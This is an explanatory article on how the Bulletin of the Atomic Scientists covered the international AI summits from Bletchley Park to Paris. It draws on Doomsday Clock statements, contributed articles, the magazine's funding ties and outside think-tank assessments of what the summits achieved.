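# How the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered the international AI safety summits

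## The Bulletin and the AI summits

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit magazine and website in Chicago that covers man-made threats to human survival, chiefly nuclear war, climate change and dangerous new technologies. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which represents how close the world is to catastrophe as the time left until midnight. Since November 2023, governments have met at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bulletin has published several kinds of text judging these meetings, some giving the view of a body within the Bulletin and others only the views of the people who signed them.

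### From the bomb to artificial intelligence

Scientists at the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin in 1945, in the months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Mecklin (2020), a later editor of the magazine, recalls that the first edition was a six-page pamphlet dated December 10, 1945. According to the Bulletin's *About us* page, the founders wanted to help the public understand what the bombings meant and to urge fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy. They also expected the bomb to be only the first of many "dangerous presents" from modern science, a phrase the Bulletin still quotes on that page.

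The Clock followed in 1947 as a way to convey the peril of nuclear weapons. It appeared on the first cover after the newsletter became a magazine, according to the publisher's *Journal overview* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sixty years later the Bulletin widened the Clock's scope. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), editor in chief John Mecklin discusses this history with Kennette Benedict, executive director from 2005. Benedict wanted the Clock to reflect climate change and other technologies as well as the bomb. Some board members objected that this would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and the Chicago Tribune made much the same complaint. Benedict answered that the early issues had dealt with all sorts of technologies, so the change restored an old interest. The Bulletin presented the new Clock to the public in January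 2007, at an event that linked Washington and London.

When Mecklin joined in 2011, the Bulletin covered three areas: nuclear, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity eventually became "disruptive technologies". Mecklin had been going to evening talks at an AI research institute in Florida since about 2006, and saw the new name as an opening for AI: "What could be more disruptive than advances in artificial intelligence?" The first AI stories were about ethics. Mecklin says they made the magazine a place for people who worried that AI might become an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Mecklin also credits the astronomer Martin Rees, one of the Bulletin's sponsors, with seeing that danger early.

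The disruptive technology heading still covers more than AI. In *Introduction*, an editor's note to that section of the 80th anniversary issue, section editor Sara Goudarzi (2025) singled out two connected forces, AI and misinformation. She contrasted people who expect human-level AI soon with those who think such talk distracts from harms already happening. Biosecurity again has its own heading on the website. Sharon Weinberger has since replaced Mecklin as editor in chief. The audience is large for a specialist publication: Mecklin put it at roughly 600,000 website readers a month, about half of them outside the United States.

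### Whose view each text expresses

Three kinds of text bear on the summits.

The Bulletin's editors and writers produce its staff reporting and interviews. Goudarzi, Matt Field and Thomas Gaulkin write on AI, and Mecklin interviewed the military technology expert Paul Scharre about global power in the age of AI. The Bulletin chooses the guests and questions for its interviews, but the opinions are those of the guests.

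Contributed articles come from outside authors, often academics or think-tank researchers. *The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023) treats each writer as an independent contractor, and nothing in it makes the writer an "agent, representative, partner, joint venturer, or employee" of the Bulletin. The writer keeps the copyright and remains responsible for accuracy, although the Bulletin may check facts and edit the text. The Bulletin alone decides whether to accept an article. Publication therefore means that the editors thought the article worth printing, but its argument is the writer's own. The legal clause on agency does not mention opinions, but it would be odd to treat an article as the Bulletin's position when its writer, by contract, does not represent the Bulletin.

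The byline is a more reliable guide here than the website's labels. The Bulletin labels some pieces "Opinion", including one on AI by Carrie N. Baker, and others "Analysis", but many outside articles are labeled only by topic.

The Doomsday Clock statement is different because the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a standing panel of experts, issues it in its own name. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) lists the board as author and Mecklin as editor. According to an editor's note, the board decides each year whether to move the hand, in consultation with a separate Board of Sponsors that then included 13 Nobel laureates. The wording can be blunt. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the board blamed a "failure of leadership" when it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

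Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, told The Walrus, for *The Doomsday Clock*, that the founding editor, Rabinowitch, set the Clock's time at his own discretion after talking to advisers, and that the job passed to the Science and Security Board after he died in 1973. The board did not yet have that name. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page, a 2008 vote split the original Board of Directors into a Governing Board, which handles money and management, and the Science and Security Board, which handles substance. Bronson also said that no formula produces the Clock's time. It is a collective judgment by experts, and a movement of a few seconds does not measure anything.

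In April 2024, the board's page carried biographies of 18 people, none of which listed AI research as the member's field. The members included climate scientists, nuclear policy specialists, an astrophysicist, a microbiologist and a former governor of California. The closest to AI were Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, and Robert Latiff, a retired general who writes about technology and war. The board can draw on others, and connecting the Bulletin to outside experts is one of its stated duties. But its statements on AI governance reflect experience in security policy and science more than specialist knowledge of the technology. This is less of a handicap when the subject is a summit, where the questions concern treaties, inspection and political will.

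The board also serves as the Bulletin's editorial advisory board and suggests new contributors. It therefore has some influence on the other two kinds of text, though advising on coverage does not mean endorsing each article.

### The summit series

The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI's risks. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on May 21 and 22, 2024. It was smaller and partly online, and *The AI Seoul Summit*,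 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists its subjects as safety, innovation and inclusivity. France held the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Summit* records participants from over 100 countries and five themes, from the future of work to global governance. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The official names went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", though the Seoul summit was named only for its city. France chose "Action" deliberately. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," the French AI envoy Anne Bouverot said, in a report by The News International (2025).

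### How much of the coverage concerns summits

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' subject tags give a rough idea of how much it covers each topic. One page of its *artificial intelligence* tag lists 12 articles, most of them from around the American election of November 2024, and none has a summit in its title. Five concern Donald Trump's policies, including a memo on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders would order a nuclear strike. Four deal with elections or democracy. The other three are an essay on the analogy between AI and the atomic bomb, a piece on why nobody can see inside AI models, and a roundup of the year's multimedia stories.

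A second tag gives a similar picture over a longer period. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *large language models* page, named for the kind of AI behind chatbots, has seven titles. Their subjects are:

- military use of AI in Iran
- Russian propaganda aimed at chatbots
- how governments can signal their intentions to avoid miscalculation over AI
- hype about chatbots
- Scharre on global power
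- regulation of AI tools for biological design
- what happened when experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to make the model GPT-4 misbehave

Again there is no summit. Staff members wrote three of the seven and outside authors the other four.

Nineteen titles are a small sample. The AI tag runs to at least six pages, and the page described above falls mostly between the Seoul and Paris meetings, when there was no summit to report. An article on regulation may also include several paragraphs on Bletchley without naming it in the headline. Still, the lists suggest that the Bulletin usually approaches AI through its effect on dangers the magazine already covered, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and disinformation, and gives less space to AI diplomacy as a subject in its own right.

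The Bulletin's newsletter during the first summit fits that pattern. On November 2, 2023, the second day at Bletchley, it led with AI researcher Gary Marcus's reaction to President Biden's executive order on AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Marcus praised the order but predicted that companies would look for loopholes and find them. Items on nuclear strategy and Hamas's drones came next. The newsletter had nothing on the summit, although it congratulated Jaan Tallinn, a member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, on joining a United Nations advisory body on AI. This was only one day's newsletter, and the magazine may have covered Bletchley elsewhere.

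One article is clearly about a summit. On February 6, 2025, four days before the Paris meeting opened, the Bulletin published a piece by Mia Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Owen J. Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its title asked whether Paris would produce a unified approach to governing AI or "just be another conference". CSET's announcement, *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach to AI governance* (2025), calls the piece an op-ed, so it is a contributed article. Because it appeared before the summit, it could only set out what its authors hoped for and feared. Daniels also co-wrote the article on signaling listed above. In the Clock statement of January 2024, the board gave its view of the first steps in governing AI. There may well be other articles, and two texts are too few to establish a Bulletin line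 on the summits.

The Bulletin's anniversary issue of December 2025 came out after three of the four summits. It gave AI a good deal of space, covering nuclear misperception, fabricated images and video, the sorting of people by algorithms, and research priorities, but no headline in the issue mentions a summit (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). One contributor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, wrote on catastrophic AI risk. According to the Bulletin's summary for newsletter readers, he thinks the need for independent voices on AI's science, risks and governance has never been greater, and that the Bulletin is well placed to supply one (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

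### The Future of Life Institute's money

That makes the Bulletin's funding relevant. On October 6, 2025, the magazine announced *The AI Power Trip* (2025), a year-long series on the growing power of AI developers, and said in the same notice that the Future of Life Institute was supporting it. Two months later Mecklin spoke of "significant funding" from the institute for major investigative reporting, but neither statement included the amount.

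The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, had a direct interest in the summits and employed an "AI Safety Summit Representative", Imane Bello. On May 20, 2024, the day before the Seoul meeting, the Future of Life Institute (2024) published recommendations for the Seoul and Paris summits. It wanted the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, to formalize their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, and it hoped this would lead to an international agency for AI. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

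The two organizations have other ties. Tallinn, whom the Bulletin congratulated in 2023, co-founded the institute. Three of its leading figures, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark, have written for the Bulletin on AI and nuclear risk.

The Bulletin makes general promises about its independence, describing itself as an independent, nonpartisan nonprofit with "one prejudice: We are opposed to extinction." Its publishing contract more specifically requires outside writers to have no personal, business or financial relationship that conflicts with their work, and to report any potential conflict before publication. These requirements don't cover the magazine's donors. The "Editorial Independence Policy" on the Bulletin's website is the place to check for any rule on what a funder may see or influence.

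The Bulletin was right to name the funder when it launched the series, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the institute chose the stories. The Bulletin announced the series eight months after the Paris summit, so this grant is unlikely to explain anything the magazine published on Bletchley, Seoul or the run-up to Paris. From October 2025 onward, a reader of the Bulletin's AI coverage has reason to keep the funder in mind, especially when an article favors the kind of international controls the institute campaigns for.

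## Bletchley and Seoul: first steps, judged too small

### What governments signed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" before turning to its risks, and returns to its benefits at the close. The section on risk begins with systems already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and calls for action on bias, privacy, fairness and human oversight. It also mentions manipulated and deceptive content.

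The signatories then turned to frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose models (and some narrower ones) that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition includes no test score or amount of computing power, so a regulator could not use it to decide which companies are covered. The signatories warned that people could misuse such models on purpose, or that developers could lose control of systems that do not follow human intentions. Part of the problem, they wrote, is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier AI would amplify disinformation. Their strongest phrase was "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not use the word "existential" or mention weapons or the military.

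The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially the unusually powerful and potentially harmful ones, and that they should meet it through safety testing and evaluations. The governments also "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but a company that declines faces no penalty.

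The governments' promises to each other were just as weak. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to those risks, support an international research network on frontier safety, and keep talking. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024. They accepted no inspections and no limits on any model. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear a total of five times in the text, and the signatories twice allowed for differences in national circumstances and laws. They also said countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

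The signatories are more impressive than their commitments. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but Russia did not. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The weakness of the text probably helped, since neither Washington nor Beijing had to change anything it was doing. Still, the two leading AI powers had signed a common account of what could go wrong, including loss of control.

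### The board's verdict in January 2024

On January 23, 2024, less than twelve weeks after the Bletchley summit, the Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock, gave the Bulletin's first institutional judgment since the meeting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. Most of the statement is about nuclear weapons and climate change, with one short section on AI. But the board complained in its opening paragraphs that governments had made "only feeble efforts" to control the life sciences and other disruptive technologies.

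The board did not take a side on whether AI could end humanity. It reported that chatbots such as ChatGPT had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risk, while others thought such claims distracted from harms already under way. It said governments should expand their recent efforts at global governance "regardless." A reader who thinks the extinction debate is overblown could therefore still accept the board's case for regulation because of disinformation, engineered disease and autonomous weapons alone.

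In a longer section on AI and other disruptive technologies, which the Bulletin published alongside the main statement, the board argued that AI can pose a physical threat only when linked to devices that act on the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would endanger humanity, but the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons. Milder forms of such links were already appearing. In work published in December 2023, a laboratory run by robots had used the output of language models to make new materials. The board feared "bad human decisions" to put AI in charge of important physical systems.

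This worry is narrower than the one governments had endorsed at Bletchley, where they treated loss of control as a hazard of the models themselves and of how little anyone understands them. The board also overlooks here that a model can affect the physical world through people as well as devices, by telling them how to do something dangerous. The board itself described this route in its main statement, warning that language models could help people without the necessary know-how obtain and use biological agents.

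The board gave military AI far more attention than the Bletchley summit had. It singled out lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention, and noted American plans to deploy thousands of autonomous weapon systems within two years. It also discussed digital surveillance by authoritarian governments, naming China as a leader, and the power private companies hold through their control of AI and social media.

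Then came the measures that governments had taken. In the main statement the board listed four:

- a proposed regulatory framework by the European Union
- President Biden's executive order on AI
- "an international declaration to address AI risks"
- a new United Nations advisory body

"But these are only tiny steps," the board wrote, and much more had to follow before there were effective rules and norms.

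The unnamed declaration is almost certainly the Bletchley Declaration. The board gave a similar list in the longer section, where "the Bletchley Declaration endorsed by 28 countries" comes directly after the European framework and the executive order, as the unnamed declaration does in the shorter list. Some doubt remains because the longer list also includes a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 51 states had endorsed. But "to address AI risks" describes Bletchley much better than it describes a declaration on the conduct of armed forces.

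The board never applied the words "tiny steps" to Bletchley by name, since they do not appear in the longer section. It also did not assess the declaration separately, but judged it together with three quite different measures: a draft law, a presidential order and a committee. The board began the passage with "Fortunately" because it was glad that many countries had recognized the need to regulate AI at all, but it thought the steps they had taken were too small.

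It did not spell out what a larger step would be, but two passages suggest an answer. The discussion of biology called the executive order useful but "not legally binding", an objection that applies equally to Bletchley. The longer section said governments would first have to agree on the domains, such as military and biotechnology applications, in which widely accepted rules or norms should govern the use of AI. They would then have to agree on what those rules or norms should be and how to carry them out. By that standard, Bletchley was a partial start on the first task. The signatories named biotechnology as a special concern but left out military uses, and they did not attempt the second task.

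The board also wanted the United States, China and Russia to begin serious dialogue on every threat it had described, including AI. It did not mention that the United States and China had both attended the Bletchley summit.

### Bulletin articles around the two summits

No Bulletin article about either summit, by staff or outside contributors, has been found from October 2023 to June 2024. The newsletters around the Bletchley summit suggest that the magazine was focused on other subjects. The October 30 issue, sent two days before the summit opened, led with a piece on preparing for a zombie apocalypse as practice for real catastrophes (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Neither that issue nor the November 2 issue had an item on the summit.

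The following Monday, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) led with a different diplomatic event, a United Nations meeting that had considered, for the first time, a resolution on helping states harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. The same issue had a piece on how hard it is to spot AI-generated content. By November 13, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) had moved on to dinosaurs and climate change, extreme heat, and nuclear weapons sharing.

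Three pieces from these months address the summits' subject matter, though none is known to discuss the summits themselves. On October 19, 2023, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) led its newsletter with science writer Susan D'Agostino's interview of Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. The headline quoted Bengio's call for a "humanity defense organization", and the two discussed taboos among researchers and why top experts disagree about the danger. Two weeks later, governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio.

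On November 9 the bioengineer Allison Berke wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that AI tools were close to being able to show people why an attempt to make a dangerous pathogen had failed. She therefore argued that the potential for misuse needs investigation now as well as later. Her example is a specific case of the biotechnology risk that the Bletchley signatories had mentioned in a single word.

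Jeff Caruso, a security researcher, took the skeptical side in a contributed article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) promoted on April 29, 2024. He accepted that generative AI can wreak havoc in many ways but thought it was no more an existential threat than computer code. The magazine published Bengio and Caruso within about six months of each other, airing the same disagreement that the board had reported in January and left unresolved.

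### What Seoul added

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more documents than Bletchley, and some were more specific. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on May 21, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the next day. In the declaration, leaders built on Bletchley by confirming a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

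In a separate text on the science of AI safety, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), the leaders affirmed the importance of coordinating that science across borders and praised efforts to create or expand government-backed institutes. They also agreed to link AI safety institutes in a network, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* lists as one of two major outcomes. The other was a set of voluntary safety commitments by companies (sixteen, according to Semafor). The companies promised to develop AI safely and, according to AP's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* (2024), to stop if they could not control the most extreme risks.

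China did not endorse the leaders' text on safety science. No Bulletin assessment of Seoul from that spring has been found.

### How well "tiny steps" holds up

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw Bletchley very differently. A week after the summit, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called it "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". The matter was urgent because the computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and the next models might use ten times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He counted among the summit's gains new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, the report led by Bengio, and an agreement to test advanced models before release. He also valued the acquaintances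 made there, since many participants were meeting for the first time and many of the ministers for digital policy were the first in their countries to hold such a post.

Cuéllar overstated the testing agreement, which would otherwise be the best answer to the board because it sounds like a real constraint on companies. He described a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies, and wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed it. Those four did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but it has no commitment to test models before release. Testing was the subject of a separate statement from the leaders' session on November 2, backed by ten countries and the European Union but none of those four. Even the governments that backed it only recognized the importance of working with companies on tests. The same ten countries and the European Union backed the safety science text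 in Seoul. China had joined the broad statement of concern, but the more practical work went ahead in a smaller group made up mostly of US allies.

Carnegie also had a stake in the outcome, as Cuéllar disclosed. Its staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit and had argued for the scientific panel and testing before release. The praise is therefore partly for Carnegie's own proposals, though that does not make it wrong.

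Cuéllar's case is stronger on institutions. The board left the AI safety institutes and the Bengio report out of both its lists, although it included a United Nations advisory body. A government that wants to regulate frontier AI needs people who can test it and a trusted account of what it can do. Bletchley helped advance both, which a count of rules alone would miss. Cuéllar also credited the summit with getting others to act sooner, citing the executive order and a draft code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. The White House issued its order in the days before the meeting, which fits his claim, but he offered no further evidence that the summit was the cause.

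Cuéllar and the board nearly agree on how much remains to be done. Cuéllar conceded at the start that the British "didn't come close" to solving every problem, and listed questions the leaders had left open, including how to define a dangerous level of capability and how to verify that countries keep their word. But he judged Bletchley against the year before, when there was hardly any AI diplomacy, while the board judged it against the danger.

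Six months after Bletchley, 25 leading AI scientists came to a view similar to the board's, which could have been premature because the board wrote before any of the new bodies had had time to do much. The scientists published a consensus paper in the journal *Science* on May 20, 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, setting out urgent priorities for governments. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) summarized their complaint that progress had been insufficient since leaders pledged at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly. Jan Brauner, a co-author, told the University of Oxford that the AI world was concentrating on ever greater capabilities, "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

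Their agreement adds some support to the board's view because they were specialists in AI research, which was not the listed field of any board member. But they were also worried enough about AI to sign a joint appeal, so they do not represent the whole field, and they wrote before the companies made their pledges in Seoul. Those pledges partly addressed the board's second task, the content of actual rules, but companies can usually drop voluntary pledges like these.

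Neither summit produced binding law, but European Union ministers approved a law governing the use of AI on May 21, as leaders met for the Seoul summit. Semafor reported the approval alongside the companies' commitments. The law had been the first item on the board's list in January, when it was still a proposal.

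## Paris and the turn from safety to competition

### The question before the summit

Days before the Paris summit opened in February 2025, Hoffmann, Narayanan and Daniels asked in the Bulletin whether it would unify AI governance or be just another conference. According to a one-sentence summary by CSET, their center at Georgetown, they discussed a summit that aimed at "a shared and effective governance framework for AI". France had set that goal itself, so Paris can be measured against it. The summary doesn't include the obstacles they saw or anything they recommended.

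The French organizers complained that only seven countries were taking part in the major international AI initiatives, while 119 were in none. They also objected that rules differed from region to region, which hurt smaller players that could not easily work across several legal systems. France wanted companies and civil society groups to help design a common framework.

This was a harder task than at Bletchley, where governments mainly had to agree on a description of the risks. The Paris summit drew a much larger group, and some of the most important governments disagreed about how far to regulate AI, if at all. The European Union had a binding AI law, which Hoffmann follows for CSET. Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks and had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

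### What Paris produced

France tried to make agreement easier by defining governance loosely. According to ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the term could mean regulation, codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, open standards or the sharing of good practice. ICT4Peace calls this an attempt to "sugar coat" state-led governance, which some people dislike, and it did not win over the skeptics. The summit's working group also had to acknowledge the limits of its talks on making different standards work together, which was one of France's main aims.

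According to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the closing statement reflected common concerns about AI's effect on sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and especially the future of work. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found no substantial commitments on safety in the statement. Yet governments already had the finished International AI Safety Report, which came out of the scientific project they had backed at Bletchley.

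The United States and Britain refused to sign even this statement. The Oxford comment attributes the British refusal to a wish to stay aligned with Washington and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. To explain the American refusal, it cites Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit, in which he sought to move the discussion away from a preoccupation with safety and toward the opportunities of AI, and warned against excessive regulation.

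Under a new administration, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was about work and inclusion. Safety rules are very unlikely to have been the reason, since the statement contained no substantive ones. Fifteen months earlier, in 2023, the United States had signed a stronger declaration that warned of catastrophic harm and loss of control.

Paris therefore did not produce the unified approach that the CSET authors had asked about. The summit still stood out because it showed how far the American and British governments had moved from the other participants, and because of the investment announced around it. The day before the opening, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment in AI infrastructure in France. The EU AI Champions Initiative followed the next day. According to the European Policy Centre, it combined €58 billion in public funds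 with a pledge by 70 European companies to spend €150 billion on AI research and development. The think tank welcomed the investment but thought it should not hide the summit's failures, which it blamed on the race between the United States and China.

### The argument over the change of course

The Paris summit changed the emphasis given to each topic more than it changed the topics themselves. The Bletchley Declaration had opened with AI's opportunities, and innovation was one of the three official subjects in Seoul. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* exaggerates the earlier summits' focus on safety when it describes the change as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which the French meant getting people and businesses to adopt AI.

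RUSI, a British think tank on defense and security, thought the change was a serious mistake. Its commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticizes the meeting for turning to "boosterism" instead of facing the gravity of a future with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and that the organizers sidelined the 100 scientists behind the safety report. It adds that companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the summit program had no session for them to account for that promise.

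There is a reasonable case for the change of subject in Paris. Vance was right that caution can do harm. A useful medical or industrial tool that arrives late, or never, is a real loss, even though nobody can identify the victims. Most of the countries in Paris do not build frontier models and have little to contribute to a meeting about the dangers of systems that a few companies make elsewhere, but jobs and access to the technology affect them directly. The safety pledges from the earlier summits were also voluntary, so it isn't obvious how much protection anyone lost when the subject changed.

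But a host can add subjects to an agenda without dropping the old ones. France could have invited the companies to report on their safety frameworks without regulating anyone or delaying any data centers, and the answers would have shown whether voluntary pledges work. If they do, Vance would have a stronger case against heavier regulation. RUSI's criticism of the missing follow-up is therefore stronger than its complaint about the mood of the event.

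The Bulletin has published people on both sides of this broader disagreement. Around the time Trump returned to office, it ran several memos to the new president by outside writers. One, by Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, was titled "Create sensible AI policies that focus on real—not speculative—concerns". Ozan Ahmet Cetin asked Trump to embrace open-source development, in which developers release their models for others to use and modify. Johnathan Falcone wanted specific guidelines for AI in nuclear command and control.

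Judging by the title of his piece, Scheirer disagrees with anyone who would organize AI policy around dangers that have not yet appeared, which is how critics often describe the Bletchley agenda. That doesn't mean he agrees with Vance, since a writer who wants officials to deal with present harms may want a good deal of regulation. The title also doesn't specify which concerns he considers speculative.

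### The Clock before and after Paris

No known Bulletin article assesses the outcome of the Paris summit, so the best evidence of how the Bulletin saw the wider turn from safety to competition is in two Doomsday Clock statements, one from just before the summit and one from almost a year after it.

On January 28, 2025, thirteen days before the Paris summit, the Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock* (2025), the board blamed national leaders and their societies for having "failed to do what is needed to change course". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) summarized disruptive technologies in one sentence, about growing dysfunction in the world's information ecosystem and "belligerence" by means of AI, drones, hypersonic weapons and activity in space.

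In the press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), board member Herb Lin asked how far machines should make or support military decisions that could kill on a vast scale. Even if a human always makes the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, governments still have to settle whether and how AI should help that person decide. Lin also raised lethal autonomous weapons and the danger that AI would accelerate the spread of bad information. He did not mention rules for the companies that build frontier models.

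Neither the press release nor the one-sentence summary mentions the AI summits. This is a little surprising, because the board's chair, Daniel Holz, said at the time that national leaders "must commence discussions about these global risks before it's too late," and they had already begun discussing AI in 2023 and were about to meet for the third time. But Holz was speaking of all the dangers together, and he was probably thinking mostly of nuclear diplomacy, since the release assigned the main responsibility to the United States, China and Russia.

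A year later, the board addressed this turn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the detailed section that accompanied the statement of January 27, 2026. The board noted that the Trump administration had revoked the earlier executive order on AI safety while rushing to apply the technology. It saw this as a sign of a "prioritization of AI innovation over safety and risk management" and added that other major powers were doing the same. It also reported that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or roll back parts of its AI Act.

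The board was in effect describing, with disapproval, the position Vance had taken in Paris, but the section doesn't mention Vance, Paris or any other summit. The executive order and the European law were two of the four "tiny steps" the board had listed in January 2024. Two years later, the order was no longer in effect and the law, though now in force, was under attack. The board didn't return to the Bletchley Declaration, the only one of the four steps that came from a summit.

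The board's claim about other major powers needed an example, such as Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, but the board gave none. The European Union fits the claim less well because it was putting a binding law into effect despite the pressure on it. The board also did not say whether it thought governments were neglecting safety for fear of falling behind a rival, which was the European Policy Centre's explanation for the failure in Paris. In this section, the board discussed rivalry among the United States, Russia and China mostly in connection with space, where it expected the American "Golden Dome" missile defense plan to deepen an arms race.

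On military AI, the board largely repeated Lin's point from the year before, now with a new reason for concern. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably be part of the systems supporting that decision. The board replied that relying heavily on opaque systems could be dangerous even with a human in charge.

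The board was most specific about information. It called governance of AI and social media platforms essential to truth and democracy, and complained that many platforms were retreating from moderation for fear of political retaliation. It also criticized Trump for distributing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical technology from a conspiracy theory, and condemned deep cuts to American research funding. A government that wants to win a technological competition should find the criticism of those cuts hard to dismiss, since the board was describing damage to the science that new technology comes from.

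The board did judge international efforts in other fields. The Bulletin's main 2026 statement discussed "mirror life", synthetic cells made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Scientists from nine countries had warned that such cells could spread through every ecosystem, and the board complained that the international community still had no plan. By contrast, its detailed section on disruptive technologies discussed AI rules only as American and European policy.

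### The power of the companies

In October 2025 the Bulletin launched "The AI Power Trip", a series produced with money from the Future of Life Institute, to examine how AI developers "are gaining control of the world's governance", along with its information, energy and military industry. Whereas the board faulted governments for giving safety too little weight, the series started from the more radical complaint that power was passing from governments to the companies they were supposed to regulate.

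In a review of 2025, disruptive technologies editor Sara Goudarzi found that Big Tech's influence on government, and its integration with it, had become "abundantly clear", according to the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A photograph of Trump laughing with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a White House dinner illustrated the point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote on catastrophic risk for the anniversary issue, also connected company power with rivalry between states. In the Bulletin's summary, some of the most powerful companies on Earth are driving AI's development while the technology becomes entangled in "high-stakes geopolitics".

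*When it all comes crashing down* (2025), a long Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the journalist Jeremy Hsu, does not discuss the summits, but it bears on the investments announced in Paris because it is about who was paying for the building boom. Large technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on chips and data centers. The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to fund the computing power it expected to need, and would probably fall $800 billion short. Companies were turning to complicated financing to cover the gap. Nvidia, for example, was investing $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy more Nvidia chips.

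Hsu then explained how people who never invested in AI could end up paying for it. Electric utilities build power plants and transmission lines to supply the data centers, and they recover the expense through the rates all their customers pay. American utilities won approval for about $29 billion in rate increases in the first half of 2025, compared with $12 billion a year earlier. If demand for AI collapses, households may keep paying for equipment nobody needs. Nearly 30 states had proposed or approved special rates for large users, and some were considering exit fees for data centers that close early. A crash could also lead the government to bail out the financial system. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, warned Hsu that a bailout would increase inequality, because much of the benefit would go to wealthy shareholders.

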